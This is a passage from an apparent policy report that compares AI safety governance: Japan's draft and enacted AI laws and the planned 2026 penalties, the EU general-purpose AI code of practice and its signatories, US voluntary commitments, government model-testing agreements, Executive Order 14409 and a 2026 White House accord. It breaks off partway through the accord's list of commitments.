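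Fourth, the developer would report regularly on its compliance, either to the government or to a third party such as the AI Safety Institute. Fifth, the government would review the reports and publish its findings. It could consult other interested parties and ask for corrections. If a developer was not complying, or after an incident, officials could demand further reports and inspect its premises. The last step was a fine or a criminal penalty. Private certification bodies could also suspend or withdraw a developer's certificate.

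The slides are inconsistent about which breaches would be punishable. One slide refers to breaches of the reporting duty and of orders, while the summary refers to breaches of duties and orders in general. On the narrower reading, a developer that ran poor red-team tests but reported them honestly would face no penalty until it disobeyed an order.

Calder's threshold of 50 points would have been acceptable under the draft law if the industry standard allowed it. If the standard had set the threshold at 20, Calder would have had to explain the difference in its next report, and officials could have asked it to change. If the industry had agreed on 50, officials would have had no express power to replace the standard, though they might have tried to correct developers one at a time.

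### What the draft left open

The authors listed the undecided points themselves, and several would have determined how well the law worked:

- **The measure of scale.** They suggested the number of parameters, the training data, or whether the model was general-purpose. Parameters would have been a poor choice, because they make mixture-of-experts models look much larger than their training compute would suggest.
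- **Designation or notification.** The state could pick out developers on its own initiative, which would require powers to investigate them first. Or developers could come forward, which would require a penalty for those that kept quiet.
- **Foreign firms.** The authors asked whether to limit the law to models behind services offered in Japan. Foreign companies provide most of the generative AI that people use there, so a law that left them out would have missed most of its target.
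- **The standard-setter.** They had not chosen between a formal standards body and a code of conduct negotiated with a wider group, or decided whether to add certification.
- **Publicity.** Developers would report to the government, but the authors had not settled whether the public would see anything.

They also left the size of the fines, the grounds for criminal penalties and the starting date for later.

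### What Parliament passed instead

Japan's parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Most of the act sets out what the government will do to promote AI. A headquarters under the prime minister, which includes every cabinet minister, draws up a national AI plan. The act covers companies of any size that develop, provide or use AI in their business, but it does not designate developers, impose the seven duties or set fines.

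The only direct duty on companies is to cooperate with government policy. The summary in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) states that businesses "must" cooperate, but FPF's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes this as a non-binding duty to make reasonable efforts, which is common in Japanese legislation. The difference has little practical effect while nobody can punish a breach.

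The government's main tool is Article 16, under which it collects information about AI, analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and can then give companies guidance, advice and information or take "other necessary measures". According to FPF, Japanese media expected the government to name offenders publicly in serious cases. This could hurt a company that depends on its reputation in Japan but would matter less to one with few Japanese customers. Matsushita, in *Roadmap for regulating artificial intelligence in Japan*, found the bill unclear on whether it applied to foreign operators.

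Under this Act, if criminals used a model stolen from Calder to attack a Japanese hospital, the government could investigate, advise Calder and perhaps name it publicly, but it could not make Calder answer its questions.

Two sets of non-binding guidelines supply more detail. The AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and economy ministries first published in April 2024, address developers, providers and business users separately. All three groups share ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, and the guidelines add recommendations for advanced models. The headquarters published the second set under the Act in December 2025. According to White & Case, it recommends matching precautions to risks, involving affected groups, managing AI throughout its life cycle and responding quickly to new risks. It also applies to overseas businesses.

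This arrangement is weaker than co-regulation, because the law sets no specific safety duties for an industry standard to fill in.

### Why the government chose the lighter law

The study group started from the premise that Japan used too little AI. It cited government figures showing that 9.1% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. Among companies, the figure was 46.8%, compared with 84.7% in the United States. Private investment was also low, and the government wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

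The group thought strict rules would do unusual damage in Japan. It believed Japanese companies take legal compliance so seriously that a new regulation may make them hold back research and products more than the law requires. It recommended legislating only where voluntary efforts were unlikely to work. It also expected a law without penalties to have some effect, since a statutory duty puts pressure on both domestic and foreign companies.

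It thought existing law already covered most of the dangers. A table in the interim report lists the statutes that apply to each risk, such as fraud and defamation law for deepfakes and the criminal ban on computer viruses for AI-written malware. The only risk with no statute listed is that people lose control of an AI with general human-level abilities.

The group was also sceptical about regulating by size. It noted that some new systems performed well without being large, so a future rule would need other criteria. CSIS adds political reasons. President Trump had revoked the American order, European leaders were worried about competitiveness, and the LDP had lost its majority in the October 2024 election, which made ambitious legislation hard to pass.

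In a survey of 17 countries that the interim report cites, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed, and 77% wanted regulation. The government responded that guidance and investigation would build trust without slowing adoption.

Three of the five people who wrote the 2024 draft sat on the two panels that produced the interim report. The LDP's later white paper describes the draft as the foundation of the Act, although the Act contains almost none of the draft's mechanisms.

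### The party asks for sanctions

By spring 2026 the LDP wanted to restore some of those measures. Its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), published on 19 May, asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for companies that ignore Article 16 requests in bad faith. As in the 2024 scenarios, the party was concerned that in an emergency Japan would have less information than the United States, Europe or China, whose laws give officials broader powers to demand it.

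The party was more cautious about compulsory reporting. It asked the Cabinet Office to keep studying whether companies whose AI serves as social infrastructure should report on their safety arrangements, and cited the 2024 draft as the model. It also argued that legislators should stop waiting for a serious accident to show that a law is needed, because AI now changes too quickly.

Asia Today's *日자민, AI법 벌칙 검토* (2026), citing the Japanese daily Yomiuri, had reported in April that, in addition to security concerns, the party was responding to deepfakes and to foreign AI services that generated images resembling Japanese anime and manga characters.

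Meanwhile the government was revising its national AI plan. The cabinet had approved the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had already asked for a fuller version by summer 2026. *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), a Cabinet Office discussion paper from April, describes working groups that were looking at investment targets, institutional reform, training, data and a stronger AI Safety Institute. The group on institutional reform met four times in February and March. The plan sets policy for the government, so any new duty on companies still needs legislation.

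### Comply or explain on training data

For copyright, the government chose a less strict approach. A panel on intellectual property broadly approved a "principle code" for generative AI businesses on 18 August 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data*. The code is not binding, despite the headline. A company either follows it or explains publicly why it does not, which is known as "comply or explain".

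Under the draft of December 2025, White & Case reports, a company would publish a statement accepting the code and explain how it applied three principles:

1. The company discloses in outline what kinds of data it used for training and publishes a summary of its policy on intellectual property.
2. If someone with a possible legal claim asks, it confirms whether it used particular web pages.
3. It answers a similar question about training material that resembles a particular output.

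Companies would also notify the Cabinet Office, which would keep a public register of their responses.

In *Japan's Draft AI IP Code Misses the Mark, Undermining US Alignment*, published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Cory argues that the third principle is impossible to follow, because a model learns statistical patterns from enormous data sets and developers of the largest models do not keep detailed records of each item. The draft softens several requirements with the phrase "to the extent technically possible and reasonable". Cory expects companies to rely on this phrase, which would leave a register with many explanations and few disclosures. He also objects that the draft sets no clear period for keeping records and could expose trade secrets.

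His objection is stronger for some requests than for others. A company that keeps records of its web crawling can check whether it collected a certain site, although, as he points out, it may have discarded the page before training. Searching all the training data for anything similar to one picture is much harder. But explanations are useful if people can compare them. If four companies answer a request and a fifth calls it impossible, a rights holder can ask the fifth why the others could do it. The register will be little use if all five give the same excuse, and the government has no penalty to discourage that.

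### Compulsory duties return

A Cabinet Office working group began discussing amendments to the AI Promotion Act on 28 October 2026 and produced an outline on 18 November. According to *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the outline's reason for the amendments is that some companies had refused to cooperate with government inquiries under Article 16. It does not name the companies.

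Some companies' refusal to give officials information is the clearest evidence so far on Japan's voluntary approach. The study group had expected companies in Japan and abroad to comply with a duty that carried no penalties, and some did not. The outline does not report how many refused or what officials asked, so it is hard to tell how serious the failure was. The refusals are also little evidence of whether industry would write good safety standards, because Japan never enacted the law that would have tested this.

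On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel presented an outline of the bill. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reported that it apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The plans differ from both earlier models:

| | Draft of February 2024 | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Outlines of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Foundation model developers that the state designates by scale and purpose | Any business that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of high-performance AI services with enough users in Japan |
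| Main duties | Seven, on testing, security and openness | Cooperate with government policy | Take safety measures; report serious harm |
| Who writes the detail | Companies or industry associations | Government, in non-binding guidelines | Government, in guidelines |
| Reports | Regular | On request, without compulsion | After serious harm or a concrete risk of it, and on request |
| Penalties | Fines or criminal penalties, amounts undecided | None | For breach of reporting duties or orders, amount undecided |

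Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026), which draws on Japanese and other news reports, describes the expected duties. Providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats. They might also have to check the identity of people who use AI with strong hacking abilities. Training compute might be used to measure high performance, but the outline gives no figure for compute or for the number of users. A company that only builds someone else's AI into its product would probably have lighter duties, because the working group thinks the original provider is better placed to make the AI safe.

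The government would first recommend a correction, then issue an order if the company ignored the recommendation without good reason. Only then could it impose a penalty. The working group calls this "indirect" because companies would be penalised for defying the government, not for weak safeguards as such. This settles the ambiguity in the 2024 slides in favour of the narrower reading. Akihisa Shiozaki, a deputy minister, told reporters that the purpose was to let the state gather enough information in an emergency, according to *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a report by Vietnam's national radio, VOV.

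It is unclear from the accounts whether a company would be penalized for hiding an incident. The 18 November outline includes penalties for breaching reporting duties, including the duty to report serious harm. Infobae's account of the later text mentions penalties only for defying an order or a request for reports. If that is the final design, a company could hide an accident without risking a penalty until officials asked about it.

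Comparing the outline with what six companies told the working group on 11 November gives a rough test of the worry about capture. The outline includes much of what they wanted, such as consistency with foreign rules, protection for trade secrets and equal treatment of foreign providers. But the study group had recommended similar things in early 2025, so the hearing is very unlikely to be the source. The outline departs from other company requests. Google asked the government to limit incident reports to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan, but the outline also covers a concrete risk of harm. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary measures insufficient and proposed binding risk reports every six months, which the outline does not include. The submissions of OpenAI's Japanese arm and of Sakana AI, a Tokyo developer, are confidential, so the public cannot make the full comparison.

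The biggest change from the 2024 draft is that the government, rather than industry associations, would write the technical detail, in guidelines. Officials could revise these as models change, which keeps the flexibility intended in the draft, but they would have more need of the expertise that critics of co-regulation say they lack. The AI Safety Institute would have a larger role and might carry out technical investigations. In its May white paper, the LDP had called for more staff and better pay at the institute, and for at least doubling the staff of the Cabinet Office's AI policy unit.

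The government plans to hold a public consultation and submit the bill to Parliament's ordinary session in 2027. The Japanese business daily Nikkei reported a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $627,000), but the official text gives no amount. The text also leaves the deadline for incident reports open, mentioning California's 15 days and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois as reference points. The government has not decided whether officials may inspect a company's premises, as the 2024 draft would have allowed.

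## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union has implemented the kind of co-regulation that Japan only drafted. Article 56 of the AI Act provides for a voluntary code of practice that adds detail to the Act's broadly worded duties. Independent experts wrote the code, and companies commented on the drafts before choosing whether to sign.

### Why the Act leaves the detail to a code

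Article 55 does not explain how to test a model for systemic risk, how much risk is acceptable, or who inside the company should decide. The Japanese argument that detailed statutes soon go out of date applies here too, but a broad duty lets a company choose the cheapest way to comply.

There was also a political reason for the code. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the member states wanted to extend the Act's draft rules for high-risk AI to general-purpose models, and the European Parliament wanted separate statutory duties. Neither proposal included a code. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments objected to untested rules for foundation models and called for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Negotiators added codes of practice in the closed talks that settled the final text.

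Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and helps organise the drafting of the code. The deadline was 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. If no adequate code emerged, the Commission could write common rules itself, so companies that disliked the process still had a reason to take part.

Under the Act, the code is a temporary measure until a harmonised standard exists. Harmonised standards are the EU's usual tool for product safety. The Commission asks a European standards body to write a technical standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Months after the code came out, the Commission had still not requested a standard for general-purpose models, so the code is likely to remain in use for some time.

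### How the experts wrote it

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024 and received 427 submissions to its first consultation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting that September. The office appointed 13 unpaid chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Most of the 13 worked at institutions outside the EU, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. One of these lawyers was Alexander Peukert, according to Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*.

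The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments after each one. Unlike the committees that write European standards, they did not need consensus and could adopt a rule that most participants opposed. Model developers had better access than other participants because they met the chairs in separate workshops. The others relied mostly on written comments and large plenary meetings. Article 56 partly justifies this, since it gives providers a role as participants and other groups only a supporting role.

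The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. On 1 August the Commission found it adequate. Digital Policy Alert notes that the finding allows for later monitoring and changes, and that the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the code separately. The next review is due within about two years of the first code.

### What a signature is worth

The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, which it expects to give them more predictability and less paperwork. Under the Act, the Commission can also take a company's commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine, which *The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes as unusual.

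A company that does not sign the code has the same legal duties as one that does, but it has to show that its own measures are adequate and can expect more requests for information.

| Route | Position in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the code | Open since August 2025 | An accepted way to demonstrate compliance, but not conclusive |
| Use other measures | Open to any provider | The company must persuade the Commission that they are adequate |
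| Follow a harmonised standard | None exists for these models | Presumption of conformity |
| Follow common rules written by the Commission | None issued | The Commission sets the detail itself |

The code's objectives expressly state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission can still conclude that a signatory broke Article 55 if it followed every measure but overlooked a serious risk that a competent assessor would have found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore overstates the benefit of signing in stating that a developer that signs and complies gains a presumption of conformity with the Act.

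The Commission can also give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by a formal legal act, a stronger power that it has not used for this code. The Act does not specify what that would mean for companies that refused to sign. On one reading, they could no longer choose other ways of complying, which would make the code close to compulsory.

### Three chapters

The transparency chapter covers all general-purpose models, except open-source models without systemic risk. It includes a form on which a provider records how it built a model and what the model can do. The copyright chapter covers every provider. It requires each signatory to let rights holders find out which web crawlers it uses to collect training data and how those crawlers respond to robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should not visit.

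The AI Office kept the template for the public summary of training content out of the code and wrote it itself, although Article 56 mentions the summary as a subject for a code. Providers therefore have to use the template whether or not they sign the code.

The safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk and has ten commitments. Most of them form a cycle that a developer completes before releasing a model and repeats when something important changes.

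### From a list of risks to a decision

Calder, the hypothetical signatory from the earlier example, begins by identifying the systemic risks of its new model. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers

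Calder must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include risks to privacy, democratic processes and the environment, and the concentration of power. A risk counts as systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Calder writes scenarios for each systemic risk, including one in which a novice uses the model to complete a dangerous laboratory procedure and releases a pathogen.

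Calder then analyses each risk. It draws on evidence that isn't specific to its model, such as past incidents, published research and expert interviews, and on evaluations of the model, which must include open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. It uses both to work out how the harm could happen and to estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate", which makes it hard to compare with another company's.

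Next, Calder compares the result with its acceptance criteria. For the four compulsory risks, these must include measurable tiers defined by what the model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present level. Calder must also add a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail.

The margin could change the outcome of the earlier example, in which Calder's model gave novices a gain of 35 points against a danger threshold of 50. Suppose Calder judges that its testers may have missed 8 points of the model's ability and that better tools may add 10 after release. The total is then 53, so the model has reached the tier. The code has no formula for the margin, so Calder chooses both figures as well as the threshold, but it has to defend all three to the AI Office.

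If a risk is unacceptable, Calder may not continue developing the model, using it internally or selling it until it has dealt with the risk. The code lists options such as delaying or restricting the release, or recalling a model already on the market. Calder could also filter the training data, monitor what users ask, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or open access in stages. Its safeguards must withstand attempts to get round them and suit the way it releases the model. Refusal training that works in a chatbot may be useless in a model with downloadable weights, because users can retrain the model. Calder then repeats the assessment and records the outcome in its Model Report.

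The companies that signed have formed a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which discusses how to apply these steps. It first met at the end of January 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model developers see EU launch task force*. Its third meeting covered forecasts of when models will reach higher risk tiers, including the idea of combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

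The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, discussed the "marginal-risk" clauses in some safety frameworks, which let a company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe one. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office wanted companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This is looser than the text of the code, which allows a developer to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If Calder may count a risk as acceptable because a rival is already causing it, the least careful developer can end up setting the standard for the rest. The office's position narrows the exception but does not remove it, and statements made at a meeting are not binding.

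The code gives developers fewer duties for a model that is no more dangerous than one they already understand. Such a "similarly safe or safer" model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks and have no known feature that would materially raise the risk. Its developer can skip the six-monthly update of the Model Report and the public summary, which saves work on smaller versions of an assessed model. The reference can also be a model that was on the market before the chapter appeared, even if it never went through the full procedure. The developer must know that model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

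### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires a signatory to divide responsibility for systemic risk among its board, its executives and its staff. The European Commission code describes an arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages risk | A board committee, such as the risk or audit committee |
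| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Carry out risk assessments and monitor the process | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

The separation between the second and third rows matters most. The executive who wants to launch a model on time manages its risks, and a colleague who isn't responsible for the launch monitors that work. The board must also ensure these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A small company can simplify this arrangement, for example by giving oversight to one board member.

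The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets Commitment 8 from its wording, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a detailed checklist for allocating the four responsibilities. It concentrates on that allocation because companies most need clarification there. Signatories were therefore still getting basic guidance on who should do what fifteen months after the code appeared. This is unsurprising for a text written in under a year, but it makes it harder to punish a company that read the commitment differently.

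### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025), a journalist at Euronews, reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The list has since become shorter. In September 2026, European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named 21 full signatories:

- **Large American developers and technology companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow.
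- **Others:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

Accexible appeared on an earlier copy of the list but is no longer on it. The Commission does not explain why names have disappeared. The best-known developers among the first signatories are all still listed.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Article 56 expressly allows providers of ordinary models to sign only the parts that concern them. It does not mention providers of the most powerful models signing a single chapter, but the Commission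 accepted xAI's partial signature, so in practice the code's three chapters can be signed separately.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. He predicted that it would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them. He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to pause the Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* also lists Chinese developers among the notable non-signatories.

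Kaplan's complaint about scope has some basis. Article 55 does not mention board committees or chief risk officers, although the Act's preamble mentions governance. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the code is meant to help providers meet existing duties, not to create new ones. That is formally correct, since Meta can comply in its own way. But officials who have found one method adequate will probably compare others with it, so a company that refuses to sign may still have to explain why it has no equivalent of Commitment 8.

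### What changed between the drafts

The public can compare the drafts, but tracing who caused each change is much harder. The chairs signed confidentiality agreements that run until July 2030.

The code's first draft had 36 pages. The second had 66 and added a layer of performance indicators. The third had 18 commitments, 16 of them for models with systemic risk, while the final safety chapter has ten commitments. The shorter list alone does not show that companies got the code weakened, because drafters can merge commitments without reducing what they require.

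The AI Office also influenced the code. In the second draft, it inserted a note suggesting that some material on the meaning of systemic risk might belong in its own guidelines instead. It kept the training-data template for itself, which took an important subject away from the chairs.

The code moved closer to what civil-society groups wanted on fundamental rights. In its assessment, *GPAI Code of Practice*, the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI credits the final version with removing language that played down these rights and requiring companies to consider them when identifying risks. This duty is still weaker than those for the four compulsory risks, because a company can consider discrimination, conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it, and do nothing more. ALLAI also complained that industry had dominated the process.

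Legal scholars objected on other grounds. An April post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that the third draft went beyond the duties in the Act, that the drafting process conflicted with EU procedural law, and that the Commission would exceed its powers if it approved the text unchanged. Bryson (2025), in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, described a worry that the process was a "Trojan Horse" in which amateurs, many with current or past ties to companies hostile to EU digital rules, bypassed the normal legislative procedure.

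These critics cannot all be right about the outcome. If companies had controlled the text, Meta would have had little reason to reject it. But the main developers had influence that nobody else had, because the code would have failed if they had refused to sign. The chairs therefore had to write something that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would accept. The glossary also gives the industry a continuing role by defining "best practice" as whatever providers of the most powerful models accept as the best method. A weak consensus among them would count as best practice, although the code often expects companies to go further and adopt the "state of the art".

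EU law deals better than the Japanese draft of 2024 with a code whose standard is too low, because the Commission can refuse to find the code adequate or write common rules in its place. Soder and Prović (2025) argue in *From Code to Compliance* that the code's success will depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it. This became a practical question in August 2026, when the Commission gained its powers to investigate and fine providers.

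### How closely signatories follow it

No published study appears to have scored signatories' safety frameworks against the final code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* comes closest, but it uses the third draft. It matches each safety measure to relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to the paper, a match is not a finding of compliance, because a passage can be relevant to a measure and still fall short of it.

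*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, directly compares signatories with other companies on openness, but not on safety. It scored 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. The signatories averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3, a marginal difference that came almost entirely from the signatories' better information about use and deployment.

| Subject | Signatories | Non-signatories |
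|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Distribution and access | 76.8% | 84.9% |
| Architecture and properties | 93.5% | 100% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Compute and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

The researchers think the other companies did better on the last four subjects because more of them publish their models' weights, which requires some documentation. Signatories may still be following the code, since much of what they promise to document goes to the AI Office and business customers, not to the public. But the result suggests that someone choosing a model cannot treat a signature as a sign of greater openness.

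The best evidence on safety frameworks is indirect. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that at least 12 companies had published or announced one. Most of these frameworks concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. These areas cover three of the code's four compulsory risks fairly well but leave out harmful manipulation, though some developers did consider further risks. Many frameworks also failed to link a model's capabilities explicitly to real-world harm, which the code's scenarios and risk modelling are meant to do.

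These findings describe the industry a few months after the code appeared, and they include companies that had not signed it. A signatory may also have given the AI Office a fuller framework than the one it published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also cautions that a gap shared by many companies may mean that the technical methods are immature. If so, the AI Office would gain little by penalising one company for a weak estimate of manipulation risk until someone develops a better way to estimate it.

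## Voluntary commitments and government testing agreements

Meta could refuse to sign the EU's code of practice, but it still has to comply with the AI Act. Most other agreements between governments and frontier developers have no such law behind them. A company can decline to sign, or sign and do little, without facing a penalty under the agreement.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple became the 16th company in 2024. Japanese drafters later adapted seven of the promises, including outside red-team tests and protection for unreleased model weights.

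The July text covered only generative models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4. It set no reporting date and named nobody to check compliance. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Executive Order 14110 partly met that condition in October 2023 by requiring reports on red-team tests and the security of model weights for the largest training runs. After President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, only the voluntary promises remained at the federal level.

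### The Hiroshima Process and the Seoul summit

The G7 governments published their Hiroshima Process code of conduct on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his order. It lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including testing throughout a model's life, reporting publicly on its limits, and sharing information about incidents. The code has no compute threshold and no penalties.

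In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, added a reporting form. Its seven parts cover subjects including risk assessment, information security, incident management and labelling AI content. Twenty organisations had completed it by that April, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Japanese telecoms companies. Companies describe their practices under the same headings, which makes them easier to compare. But the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them, and two companies can both truthfully say they test for biological risk when one spends a day on it and the other three months.

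At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The first 16 included Zhipu AI from China and a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi. The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

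On paper, this goes further than the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which do not require a company to hold back a model. However, each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

### Testing by agreement

Under a testing agreement, officials examine the model themselves instead of reading the developer's account of it. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute has no statutory power to demand a model, so it relies on companies to provide one. In late 2024 it worked with its American counterpart to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

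The American body is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that officials may test models before and after release, and in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model can do if someone bypasses its safeguards.

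Such a test would help in the earlier example of Calder, whose model raised novices' success rate at a dangerous procedure by 35 points. CAISI could measure the gain independently and might find 45 points. But CAISI could not make Calder lower its danger threshold from 50 points or delay the release.

The arrangement is also fragile. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. Its previous director held the job for four days, reportedly because the White House distrusted his ties to Anthropic. The article says all five major laboratories have agreements, but its count omits Meta. At the end of June, Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to share its models voluntarily, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, a New York Times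 reprint.

### India's guidelines

India's government published AI governance guidelines in November 2025. They set out seven principles, including one that favors innovation over restraint, and conclude that the country does not need a separate AI law for now. Existing laws on information technology and data protection would deal with most harms, and companies would adopt voluntary measures for the rest. The guidelines also propose a coordinating group of ministries and regulators, with technical advice from an AI safety institute.

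India took a similar approach as host of the February 2026 AI summit. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the summit's New Delhi Declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", whereas the first summit's declaration in 2023 focused on safety and equitable access.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House, which had opposed most AI regulation, began drafting an order on government access to such models before release. An early version gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while companies wanted 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The White House called off a signing in May after the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned the president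 that the order would slow innovation. On 2 June Trump signed a version that set the period at 30 days.

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build two things. One is a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that designation. The other is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

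- ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, to help protect critical infrastructure

The order's 30 days run before a model is released to the trusted partners, although press reports generally describe them as running before public release. The government could therefore see a model well over a month before the public does. But "up to 30 days" is only a maximum, so a company that offers two days, or none, breaks no rule. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

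This test measures capability directly, while the compute thresholds in state law only approximate it. The test could therefore identify a small model that is unusually good at hacking. However, it covers only hacking, and developers cannot run it themselves because the benchmark is classified.

The framework is also secret. Officials met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, which companies had seen it or when they would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished the next day (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a list of test attacks would help attackers, but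 secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who takes part and what the government may do with the results.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page agreement on safety controls with six technology executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the meeting but did not sign.

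The idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who also circulated the draft, according to reports that Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, summarises. Meta had refused the EU's code partly because of the legal uncertainty it saw there. The accord is a much easier document to sign, with four commitments and no penalties:

1. Run internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into systems.
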